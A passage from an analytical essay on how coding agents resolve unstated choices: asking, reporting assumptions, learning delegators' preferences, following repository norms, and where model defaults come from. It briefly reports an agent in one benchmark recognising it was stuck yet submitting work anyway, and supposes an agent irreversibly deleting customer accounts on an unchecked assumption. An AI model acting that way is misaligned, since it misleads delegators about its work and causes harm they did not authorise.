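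The wording of a question can reintroduce the agent's defaults. Someone who has never compared the alternatives may just say yes to "Should the app hash passwords with bcrypt?", and the question omits the option of paying another company to handle logins. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. The programmer may have been sensibly respecting the project's rules, or may have given up a real preference because the screen made another answer look settled. Open questions would avoid some of this steering, but people in the pilot studies found writing out every answer too much work. As a compromise, Aporia lets programmers add comments and their own decisions, which helps only if they can think of an option that the agent left out.

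Some delegators have no view until they see a result. Three participants found it hard to change direction with Aporia, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. In the Upwork conversations behind Li and colleagues' benchmark, an average of 69.2% of the requirements that clients added after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps in some cases because the client had seen an early version. An agent serves delegators who need to see something first better by giving them a rough version that is easy to change. Mistakes in it take little effort to repair, so under the rule the agent should proceed.

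### Proceeding and reporting assumptions

An agent can also make the choice itself, tell the delegator what it assumed, and continue working. For the accounts request, it might report that the instructions did not mention repeated failed logins and that it has set no limit on them. This avoids an interruption and still gives the developer an early chance to correct the guess.

The advantage depends on how much time an early correction saves. Suppose the agent again has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that a mistake takes 2 minutes to fix when the agent finishes but 30 minutes once other code depends on it. If the agent says nothing and the delegator discovers mistakes late, the average loss is 6 minutes. Asking takes one minute. Reading a line in the agent's report takes ten seconds, and early repairs bring the average to 34 seconds. But a delegator who skips the line still loses 6 minutes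 on average, so reporting beats asking only if the delegator reads the line and acts on it at least 92% of the time.

Proceeding without asking can reduce the total effort when corrections are easy and reliable. In one question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an answer after receiving it. The REVOIR method asked fewer questions than when its answers were final, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods did not adapt this way.

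Real delegators may not read every report so carefully. Kasibatla and colleagues note that users of an earlier tool, Pail, which identified the model's implicit decisions, struggled with information overload. In their own study, several programmers lost track of decisions in Claude Code's long plans and conversations, and most did not always look at the tests from either tool. They did return to the Decision Bank, which they could take in at a glance. These findings favour a short list of assumptions, with the most consequential first, over a full account of the work.

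An agent can report an assumption only if it recognises that it has made one. Claude Opus 4.6 could often have written a useful report in *HiL-Bench*, because in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models usually failed to notice the gap in their information, so they would have had nothing to report. Reporting also comes too late for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes forty customer accounts on the assumption that they are test data, reporting that assumption will not restore them.

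## The case for learning the individual delegator

People who delegate to an agent every week face many of the same open choices each time. A developer who has an agent replace bcrypt with scrypt in one app will probably want scrypt in the next one too. If each replacement takes three minutes and the agent never remembers the preference, the developer spends an hour on replacements over twenty apps. An agent that remembered the first correction would save 57 of those minutes.

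Advocates of learning the individual want the agent to treat every choice, answer and correction as evidence about the person delegating the task. Over time it should need fewer instructions and stop treating the delegator as average. People with unusual preferences gain most, because a fixed default would keep misjudging them however long they used the agent. Many developers discover a preference only when an agent goes against it, so they can't list everything they care about in an instruction file, which could otherwise do the same job.

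### Learning from edits

An early version of the idea used corrections that people often make anyway, such as rewriting parts of an email drafted by a writing assistant before sending it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which the agent infers unstated preferences from such edits. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that best explains an edit, and stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their stored preferences and adds the result to the prompt. The model itself doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

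In the main test, GPT-4 simulated the user on two tasks, summarizing and writing emails, with 200 documents for each. The simulated preferences varied by document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But two simpler methods, which learned one preference for all documents, led to 20% and 35% more editing of summaries than no learning. An agent can therefore do worse than its default when it applies a preference learned from one kind of work to another.

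CIPHER also treats few or no edits as agreement, and stores its guess at the user's preference as correct for that document. A coding agent built this way would wrongly infer that a developer approves of its code when the developer previews the finished page and never looks at the code.

Later researchers extended the idea from edits to conversational feedback. They also moved beyond single documents to agents that update their record of a person's preferences over many sessions. Three recent designs show how such an agent can work.

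### Three ways to build a learning agent

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the developer. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else wants or believes.) The second agent's memory has three layers: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall model of the developer's coding preferences and ways of communicating.

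1. When the coding agent is unsure what the developer wants, it sends a question and the current session to the second agent.
2. The second agent starts from its overall model of the developer and can search the older records and analyses.
3. It replies with suggestions and a confidence score. For the accounts request, it might report that this developer avoided added packages in two earlier projects.
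4. After the session, it analyses what the developer said and did, then updates the overall model.

TellOnce concentrates on corrections. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, designed it to turn a developer's remark into a rule for later tasks.

1. A language model examines each message for a correction that might be worth keeping.
2. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the words refer to. It must support any rule with exact quotations from the developer.
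3. It decides whether the requirement should last, where it applies and what exceptions it has. It then compares the requirement with the existing rules, and may revise one of them instead of adding another.
4. Where possible, it prepares an automatic check and tries it on invented examples before putting it into use.
5. In later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the relevant rules and runs the checks as it works. A failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision.

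Suppose a developer says that in this project the agent must preserve comments explaining why a workaround exists. TellOnce's check compares the file before and after an edit, and fails if the workaround is still there but its explanation is gone. This check needs a language model's judgment, whereas ordinary code can enforce a word limit. If TellOnce cannot produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it still shows the rule to the agent as guidance.

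*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks questions before acting and learns from corrections afterwards. The agent first searches its notes on the user. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks a question and saves the answer. It then acts, and updates its notes if the user objects to the result. Asking helps when the agent detects that it lacks information, while corrections help when it is confidently wrong, perhaps because the user's taste has changed.

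Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose an agent does *T* tasks, of which a share *γ* are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change *K* times. On each ambiguous task the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers each. If users answer truthfully, every question cuts the chance of a wrong choice by a factor of *m*, and every correction reveals the right action, then

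expected mistakes ≤ *K* + *γT* / *m*ᵏ.

If 30 of 100 tasks are ambiguous, the user's preferences change twice and the agent asks one four-way question per ambiguous task, the limit is 2 + 30/4 = 9.5 mistakes. The proof also shows that if a user switches once between two options, at a random point in 100 tasks, an agent that neither asks nor learns from corrections makes at least 25 mistakes on average. Real users will often break these assumptions, for example by saying something is wrong without saying what would be right.

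### What the designers' own tests found

The best evidence from people doing their own work comes from a three-week study by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in which 17 professional developers used ToM-SWE on their everyday tasks. It made 174 suggestions in 209 sessions, and the developers accepted 74.1% outright and another 12.1% after changing them. One developer said it helped them write out rules "I already have in my previous conversations".

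This study had no control group, and a high acceptance rate does not show that the suggestions were tailored to each developer. One suggestion was to add tests for a new function, which would suit many developers. A stronger test would mix suggestions based on a developer's own profile with suggestions based on a stranger's, without telling the developer which were which. The confidence scores may be more useful than the acceptance rate. In a sample of 50 suggestions, successful ones typically had 90–95% confidence and failures often had lower scores, such as 70%, so an agent could ask the developer when its confidence is low.

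The same team also built a benchmark from 453 real coding sessions. They derived 15 developer profiles, gave each a history of 20 past sessions, and had GPT-5 play the developers. The agents received vague versions of 500 software problem reports. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems alone and 59.7% with the second agent's help, although the paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%. Letting the coding agent search the raw history itself was less effective, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

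The jump to 59.7% is weaker evidence for learning preferences than it appears, because success meant that the software passed its tests, not that the code suited the developer. Some of the simulated developers answered only the first of several questions, or refused to answer once work had started, so the second agent may have helped mainly by showing the coding agent how to get information from them. It also raised success from 51.9% to 63.4% on the *Ambig-SWE* tasks, which come with no personal history, so part of its benefit probably comes from the extra reasoning of a second model. The simulated developers' ratings did take their preferences into account, and these rose from 2.57 to 3.62 out of 5.

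TellOnce draws on two months of one real developer's sessions with coding agents. Zhou, Guo and colleagues turned the developer's past corrections into 19 tasks with 29 preferences to follow, and removed those preferences from the instructions. On average, six models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no record of the corrections, 42.5% with the general-purpose memory system Mem0, 55.0% with a full list of rules, and 70.1% when the relevant rules came with explicit conditions and checks. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, which shows that an agent can have its delegator's preferences available and still not follow them.

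In the main test, three simulated users corrected the agents during practice tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave it new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark of long, multi-step scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna without memory broke at least one preference in 99.8% of rounds. The rate was 73.6% with PGMem, the best competing memory system, and 34.7% with TellOnce. When Luna received all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, the rate was 54.6%, which suggests that about half of TellOnce's gain over PGMem came from better rules and the rest from selecting the relevant ones and checking them. Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference in 68.8% of rounds with the full TellOnce system.

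The simulated users in that test were only partly realistic. A comparison with the records of five real AI researchers showed that the simulation method was good at predicting when a person would correct an agent, but in about a third of those cases it did not identify the preference behind the correction.

Liang and colleagues used only simulated users, 40 for a household robot and 20 for a shopping agent. Each agent learned a set of preferences, was tested on new tasks without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and then took a final test. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right in the two tests.

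| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that only asked questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory. Once it had saved a confident note, it no longer detected any ambiguity and stopped asking, even though its notes were out of date. Corrections accounted for most of the improvement after preferences changed. Adding questions made little difference to the final household score but prevented many of the early mistakes.

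The researchers gave the household users unconventional preferences, so these results probably overstate how much an average person would gain. One agent without notes brought a user coffee because it is a "commonly preferred drink", when the user wanted herbal tea. With ordinary users, that guess would be right more often. The simulated users also noticed every mistake. People can see that they have the wrong drink, but a developer may never notice that the login page has no limit on password guesses, and so never correct the agent.

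All of these results come from the people who created the designs. The later discussion of memory covers independent tests of personal guidance and cases in which agents misapply what they remember.

### A lasting preference or a one-off request

The central technical problem for a learning agent is deciding how broadly a remark applies. Suppose the agent adds user accounts and also reorganises half the project's files, and the developer replies, "keep this change small". The same words could mean that the developer wants little risk today because the app goes live tomorrow, that they want small changes throughout this project because a colleague has to review them, or that they dislike large changes in any project.

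The two possible mistakes can waste very different amounts of the developer's time. If the agent forgets a lasting preference, the developer can repeat it in ten seconds. If it saves a one-off request, it may leave the tests out of next month's password reset, and the developer may spend ten minutes finding out why. Let *p* be the chance that the remark expresses a lasting preference. On these figures, saving it reduces the average time lost on a later task only if *p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 600, which means *p* must be above about 98%. If the developer could spot and cancel an unwanted rule in ten seconds, the threshold would fall to 50%. An agent should therefore be slower to save preferences whose effects are hard to see.

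The agent built by Liang and colleagues does little to separate the two cases. It asks a language model whether feedback contains "any personalized information", but not how long that information will hold. It would probably save a note that the developer prefers small changes. It can record a condition if the user states one, as in the example of a user who normally drinks Coke but says she prefers tea when sleepy. If the developer states no condition, she can correct the note only after the agent has made a change that is too small. The agent also merges new feedback into similar notes and replaces the old text, so it may lose the original wording.

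ToM-SWE keeps that wording in its session records. A request for a small change first goes into the analysis of one session, while the overall model is supposed to capture patterns across sessions. If the developer makes the same request in five sessions out of six, the second agent can reasonably treat it as a habit. But a language model identifies these patterns, and it may infer too much from a single message. In a sample record from Zhou, Chen and colleagues, the message "Help me migrate the user data" leads to a preference for "incremental migration with validation". The developer may have shown this preference elsewhere, but a model could also have supplied it from general engineering practice, which would be projection. In the field study, developers could guard against this by rejecting a suggestion before the coding agent used it. One suggestion was to keep code edits minimal, which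 a developer planning a large redesign could have refused.

TellOnce relies mainly on how the developer phrases the remark. It treats "be detailed this time" as an exception for one task and "from now on, be more detailed" as a change to a stored rule. Because "keep this change small" refers to one change, TellOnce would probably follow it once and save nothing. "In this project, keep changes small" would create a rule for the project. If the developer later asked for a large redesign, that request would take precedence without deleting the rule. A check for the rule would be harder to create, since somebody has to decide what counts as small.

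Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions, made by phrasing 24 recurring requests in eight ways. TellOnce saved none of the 48 that applied to a single task and held back all 24 that did not make clear when they should apply. It accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. These results show that TellOnce can recognise phrases such as "this time" and "from now on". They are weaker evidence of how it handles remarks whose wording does not reveal what the person wants, because the researchers chose each phrasing to have one right answer.

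Such caution can cause an agent to miss a lasting preference. A developer who says "keep this change small" in every session might never get a rule, because TellOnce looks for context only within the current session and does not count requests that it previously declined to save. ToM-SWE is better able to notice the repetition, but less strict about what it infers from it. An agent could combine their strengths by waiting until a request recurs and then asking whether it should apply from now on, and where. The developer can answer in a few seconds, and the answer helps with later tasks. It may also show that the developer is only following the team's review policy, in which case the rule should be saved for the project rather than for the developer.

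## The case for following the project's own rules

Advocates of following the project's own rules argue that, on shared work, an agent should fill gaps in a request using the project's instruction files, contributor rules and established code, rather than the tastes of the average developer or the person delegating the task. For example, when a developer asks for small changes because the team's review policy requires them, the request reflects the project more than the developer's own taste. A colleague who delegates the next task should therefore get small changes too, while the same developer may welcome large ones in their own app.

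### Project norms and personal preferences

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a repository's norms as the requirements, recommendations and code conventions that guide how developers implement, test and document changes. Norms apply to everyone who changes the repository, whereas a preference belongs to one person, who takes it from project to project. On the accounts request, the names of database columns should usually follow a norm, because everyone who later queries the database has to use them. The length of the agent's closing report is a matter of preference if only the developer reads it. OpenAI recommends the same division between Codex's personal and repository files.

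Advocates put the project's rules ahead of the delegator's preferences on shared work because other people have to work with the result. A delegator may spend an afternoon on a feature that colleagues then maintain for years. If five developers' agents each follow their own developer's taste in error handling, anyone fixing a bug may have to learn five styles. A mediocre convention used throughout the code can therefore be easier to work with than a better one used in only a fifth of the files.

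Colleagues can also inspect and amend a written rule. The repository records changes to its instruction file, and anyone on the team can propose a new one. Anthropic says the notes Claude Code saves from a developer's corrections stay on that developer's machine, so colleagues can't see or dispute them. A shared rule also lets the whole team benefit from one correction. OpenAI advises teams to add feedback to the instruction file when reviewers have given it more than once. If eight developers would each spend three minutes correcting their own agents, writing down the first correction saves the other seven a total of 21 minutes.

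Delegators usually want their colleagues to accept the work, and projects differ a great deal in how they receive it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied GitHub pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject) from coding agents. Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long they took to merge or close these requests, even after adjustment for the change, the agent and the project's visible features. In 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both agents and people, the between-project variance was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for people's. This supports following project norms only indirectly, since a long wait may just mean that the maintainers are busy. Russo also found that projects merged agents' pull requests within two minutes, without any recorded review or comment,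 about three times as often as people's, so an agent can't count on a reviewer to notice that it broke a rule.

### How instruction files reach an agent

The harness finds the instruction files, joins their text and sends it to the model. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the order for Codex. Codex reads the developer's personal file first, then goes from the project's top folder down to the folder where the developer started it, taking at most one file from each. Later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, so a long file in the top folder can leave no room for more specific ones further down.

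Claude Code also loads broad instructions before specific ones, starting with any company-wide policy, then the developer's own file, then the project's. It loads instruction files in subfolders only when it works on something there. The model receives the instructions as an ordinary message, and Anthropic warns that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. A team that needs certainty has to use a hook, a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. Anthropic also recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less well.

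A developer's private notes can accidentally displace the team's rules. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. CLAUDE.local.md holds a developer's private notes on one project. If a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer unless they change a setting.

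### When a habit conflicts with a rule

The sample personal file in OpenAI's guide includes the line "Prefer `pnpm` when installing dependencies." Both pnpm and npm download the packages a JavaScript project needs, and each records the exact versions in its own lock file. Suppose a developer with this line in their personal file joins a project whose instruction file requires npm. They ask an agent to add user accounts, and the agent needs to install a login library. If the agent uses pnpm, it leaves npm's lock file out of date, and a colleague's next installation may fail or fetch a different version.

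On the project-first view, the agent should use npm and mention in its report that the project's rule took precedence. It should still use pnpm in projects that have no such rule. It should not save a note that the developer now prefers npm, because it used npm only to meet this project's requirement. If the developer thinks pnpm would be better for everyone, they can propose changing the rule, along with the lock file and automated builds that depend on it.

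The case is different if the developer types "use pnpm for this". The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, says that an explicit instruction from the user overrides the file. The developer has made the choice, so the agent should follow it and point out the conflict before colleagues run into it. A line in a personal file deserves less weight, since the developer probably wrote it without this project in mind.

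Vendors disagree about whether personal or project rules should take priority. Codex gives project rules priority, and so does the code editor Cursor, according to Cursor's *Rules*. GitHub gives personal instructions the highest priority in Copilot Chat on its website. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* now says that neither personal nor project rules override the other in Claude Code and that Claude may follow either. An earlier version of the page gave project rules higher priority.

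| Tool | Stated order, highest priority first | Choice this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Project files, personal file | npm |
| Cursor | Team rules, project rules, personal rules | npm |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | Personal instructions, repository files, organisation instructions | pnpm |
| Claude Code | No order between personal and project rules | Either |

GitHub's order makes more sense than the example suggests, because GitHub's sample personal instructions are preferences about the language and style of replies, which a project has little reason to overrule. But any order based only on who wrote an instruction will sometimes be wrong, since developers also put coding habits in their personal files and teams put matters of tone in shared ones. Developers can avoid the problem by including the exception in the instruction, for example "prefer pnpm unless the project uses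 something else". All four tools send the model both sets of instructions, so even where a vendor states an order, the model has to apply it correctly.

### RepoNorm and the rules outside instruction files

Many project norms are missing from instruction files. In a study by He and colleagues, the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, and the agent also wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code. But it left out the entry in the list of changes that Jinja's contributor guide requires.

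Their system, RepoNorm, collects such norms before any task begins.

1. It gathers explicit norms. A program scans guides, configuration files and automated workflows, and a language model turns what it finds into candidate norms, each with a rule, the files it governs, and any conditions and exceptions. "For new tests, use pytest" becomes a rule about the test folder that applies only when someone adds a test. A second check would catch a candidate that extended the rule to existing tests.
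2. It infers implicit norms from code. In Jinja, several filters (functions that transform a value in a template) return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. RepoNorm might start with the hypothesis that every filter that reduces a list to one value does this. It then lists the code that the hypothesis covers and looks for counterexamples. The filter that adds up a list returns zero, so RepoNorm narrows the hypothesis to filters that pick out one element, such as the first or the largest, and checks again.
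3. It verifies both kinds against the current repository. If a specific question remains, it searches the Git history, which is the project's record of past changes. It could check, for instance, whether developers kept the "undefined" value when they reorganised the filters. It then accepts the candidate, rejects it or holds it for review.
4. It delivers the accepted norms as text files, arranged by the part of the project they govern. Each norm comes with its evidence and a label: "required", "recommended" or, if only the code supports it, "observed". The coding agent decides which ones to read and apply.

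He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. Three models attempted every task under three conditions: with no added guidance, with general documentation from a tool called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's norms. With help from other models, the researchers compiled 160 reference norms and wrote automated checks for them. The compliance rate is the share of applicable norms that a solution satisfied, averaged over tasks. Contribution norms cover things such as tests, style and lists of changes, while behavioural norms cover how the software runs and fits with other software. Each cell below gives the result without added guidance, then with RepoNorm.

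| Model | All norms | Contribution norms | Behavioural norms | Tasks passing every functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 59.5% → 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 44.6% → 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% |

The models already followed most behavioural norms, perhaps because code that breaks them often doesn't work. Nearly all the improvement came from contribution norms, which an agent can ignore without failing a test. Compliance with norms missing from the task description also rose, from 43.4–52.1% to 49.7–61.3%, depending on the model. CodeWiki's documentation changed overall compliance by less than two percentage points, so describing a project to an agent doesn't seem enough to make it follow the project's rules.

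The gains in functional success, of 5.8 to 9.1 points, were not statistically significant, and each model attempted each task only once per condition. The experiment therefore supports the claim that written norms make agents' work fit a project better, but not that they make the software work better. Even with RepoNorm, the models satisfied every applicable norm and passed every test on only ten, six and two of the 121 tasks, compared with four, three and one without it.

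RepoNorm also missed most of the norms that mattered for these tasks. The accepted norms fully covered 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly covered another 28. GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of accepted norms to be entirely correct, and mostly agreed with two human reviewers on a smaller sample. When another model reviewed the candidates RepoNorm had held back and accepted some of them, full coverage rose to 84 norms but precision fell to 75%. A team that gets more complete rules this way also gets more false ones, and an agent may give a false rule more weight than its own guess. RepoNorm took about nine minutes to prepare each set of norms, and agents that used them spent about a quarter more time coding.

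### What the code leaves out

Critics can object that a repository shows what developers did, but seldom who wanted it or why. Suppose an app already uses bcrypt. The original developer may have compared several methods, copied a tutorial, deferred to a colleague or accepted an earlier agent's default. The code looks the same in all four cases. If nobody cared about the choice, an agent that keeps bcrypt when the delegator prefers scrypt gains only consistency. If the choice came from an earlier agent, following the project may mean repeating a model's default, a problem discussed in its own section below.

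He and colleagues partly allow for this objection. They use the "observed" label to warn the agent that a norm rests only on code, and RepoNorm never accepts or rejects a norm based on Git history alone. But the history of a convention may show only that developers kept it, not that they would mind if someone changed it. Other tools can fail to distinguish a habit from a rule. Claude Code's `/init` command, for example, analyses a project and writes a first instruction file that includes the conventions it discovers. Unless a developer reviews the file, a pattern that nobody chose deliberately can reach later agents as an instruction.

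Defenders of the project-first view can reply that teams should write down their reasons. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, repairs certain malformed characters when its encoder rejects them. A comment explains why, which helps readers see that new code calling the same encoder needs the same repair. In the password example, a note might say that the team uses bcrypt because its existing customers' passwords are stored as bcrypt hashes. An agent would then know that it should keep bcrypt in this app and that the reason doesn't apply to a new app. A note that the team had no strong reason for its choice would also be useful, because the agent could then give more weight to the delegator's preference.

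Some of Claude Code's features already help preserve reasons. According to Anthropic, its `/doctor` command suggests cutting from an instruction file what Claude could work out from the code, while keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. Its automatic memory saves project decisions that the code and Git history don't reveal. But that memory stays on one machine, so a team has to copy the reasons into the repository before anyone else can use them.

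Written reasons help only if agents apply them. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way of encoding text to Tiktoken, it left out the repair despite the comment, and its code still passed all 18 functional checks. The reasons also have to be true. If an agent picks bcrypt by default and later has to explain the choice, it can easily give a sensible technical argument that nobody on the project considered.

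## Where agents' defaults come from and whether most people share them

Whichever view an agent follows, it has to use its default for some choices, because delegators don't answer every question, new profiles are empty, and no project has a rule for everything. The shared-default view depends most on the default, since its defenders justify the default as what most people would choose.

Models acquire their defaults from training text and raters' judgments, and vendors then add their own instructions. Nobody surveys the people who delegate tasks when setting these defaults, and any of these sources can make a default differ from what most people would choose.

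### What training text counts

A language model starts by learning to predict text, including a lot of public code. If most Python tutorials on storing passwords import bcrypt, the model learns to expect bcrypt in such code and tends to use it when a request doesn't specify a method. Its defaults are a rough guide to what is popular, because they depend on how much text uses a tool rather than how many people do. Five hundred learners who publish copies of one tutorial can add far more text than five hundred professionals whose employers keep their code private. Old projects also stay online for years after their authors have moved on to other tools.

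The same process affects visual style. According to Amplifying, Anthropic uses the term "distributional convergence" for the way its models' web designs drift towards safe colours and fonts. A safe font is common because it looks acceptable on almost any site, not necessarily because most people would like it best for their own. The owners of a bakery and a law firm may both accept it even though each wanted something else.

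A model that defaults to the most common choice can also follow the wrong group. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. On general programming tasks that named no language, the models used Python 90–97% of the time. The researchers then asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects to which Python is poorly suited. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations, and no model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Seven of the eight models most often chose Python for a low-latency trading platform. Most programmers who build such platforms would presumably choose a faster language, so the models followed programmers in general instead of the relevant group.

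Frequency doesn't fully explain the preference for Python either. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so Twist and colleagues think that an even sample of public code would have produced more varied choices. They suspect that the models' developers gave Python extra weight when selecting the training text or during later training. The models' defaults also usually differed from their own advice. When the researchers asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language that the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

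### How one reward combines different tastes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's judgments. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those picks, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Each answer gets one score for all raters, so if they disagree for reasons that aren't in the reward model's input, such as their budgets or experience, the score has to combine their tastes.

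Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that training a model on people's preferences combines those preferences by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda score reflects how often voters prefer it to each of the other options, on average. An option that is almost everybody's second choice can therefore beat one that is the favourite of a majority.

Imagine 100 raters who compare three ways of adding logins to a small web app. Fifty-five of them like a paid login service best, then a free library, then custom code. The other 45 don't want a monthly fee, so they put the library first, custom code second and the paid service last. If every rater compares every pair, the options win this many comparisons:

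| Option | Against the paid service | Against the library | Against custom code | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Free library | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| Custom code | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

The library gets the highest reward, even though 55 of the 100 raters prefer the paid service to both alternatives. A standard reward model fitted to these comparisons would predict that about 63% of raters prefer the library to the paid service, but only 45% do. If the comparisons had left out custom code, the paid service would have won 55 to 45. The default therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers showed the raters.

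The library might still be a good default, since nobody ranks it last. Sunstein would want to know how strongly each group feels, which Borda count doesn't measure. A single score also hides disagreement, because an option that everyone likes moderately can get the same score as one that half the raters love and half dislike. An agent that sees only the score therefore has no reason to ask a question when the raters are split.

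It is unclear how much this affects any particular choice of tool. Raters usually compare whole answers, which also differ in accuracy, length and tone, so they may hardly notice which library the code imports. There is better evidence that later training in general can change a model's preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examined which publishers, journals and shops models favour. Two of the models had the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but markedly different preferences after different later training.

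### Why familiar answers win

Raters may also favour an answer because it feels familiar, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias. They model a rater's reward for an answer as its true quality plus *α* times the logarithm of the probability the model gave it before preference training. Developers normally also penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, with strength *β*. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to the earlier ones raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*.

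Suppose a model originally used three equally good libraries in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers. If *α* equals *β*, the power is 2 and the first library's share rises to 66%. If *α* is four times *β*, the power is 5, the first library's share rises to 92%, and the third's falls to about 1%.

If the original shares matched those among developers, this training would make the model pick the majority's favourite more reliably, which suits the shared-default view. But anyone who used the model's answers to judge what people want would conclude that nearly all developers prefer that library, when about half do not. And if the training text modestly overstated a library's popularity to begin with, typicality bias would amplify the error until the model picked that library almost every time.

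### What vendors add

The system prompt, which is the set of instructions a vendor adds to every request, doesn't seem to explain most of an agent's choices of tool, though it could specify tools just as it can direct coding style. Amplifying found that the prompt for Codex deals mainly with version control and reading AGENTS.md files, and names no preferred frameworks. The models that Twist and colleagues tested had strong preferences even without a system prompt.

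A vendor can also set a default through the design of its product. In a test by Amplifying (2026), OpenAI's Dots, an agent that builds apps, published an app on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using other companies' services. Most users might want that because it saves them from opening other accounts, but the default also benefits OpenAI, so it is poor evidence of what users would choose.

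Ownership could influence coding agents less directly. Ong compared OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex's main recommendation for feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) was Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 responses. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its responses but never put it first. When asked which program should run JavaScript code, Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of 30 responses. Codex chose Bun in 13%.

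Ong stresses that these gaps are only correlations, because differences in documentation or training text could produce the same pattern. Testing each company's models from before and after the purchase would be more informative. If Claude already preferred Bun before Anthropic had a stake in it, ownership probably isn't the cause.

### Which libraries and services agents pick

Twist and colleagues also tested which Python libraries models use when the request names none. They gave the eight models 525 tasks, asked for three answers to each, and required at least one external library. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often, which are mainly for data analysis. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. Each model used only 32–39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. The preferences were similar when the researchers relaxed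 the requirement to use a library.

The models also favoured established libraries over newer ones with fast-growing support. For web servers, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%. They used pandas in 58% of computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative. But the researchers measured support by GitHub stars, which record interest rather than use. Most programmers may well have preferred Flask and pandas at the time, so these results don't show that the models departed from the majority. The unnecessary uses of NumPy are a better sign of a model-favoured choice.

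Newer models seem to have the opposite habit. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests in four new projects, covering 20 categories of tool. They used three models, five phrasings of each request and three runs of each phrasing, which produced 2,430 responses. Other Claude agents identified a main choice in 2,073 of the responses. In another 136, Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead.

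Claude Code mentioned Redux, a widely used library for managing an app's data, 23 times, but never as its main choice. Jest, a well-known testing tool, got 4% of the choices in its category, while the newer Vitest got 59%. The newest of the three Claude models generally chose the newest tools. Each percentage in the table below comes from at most 15 responses.

| Open choice | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
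|---|---|---|---|
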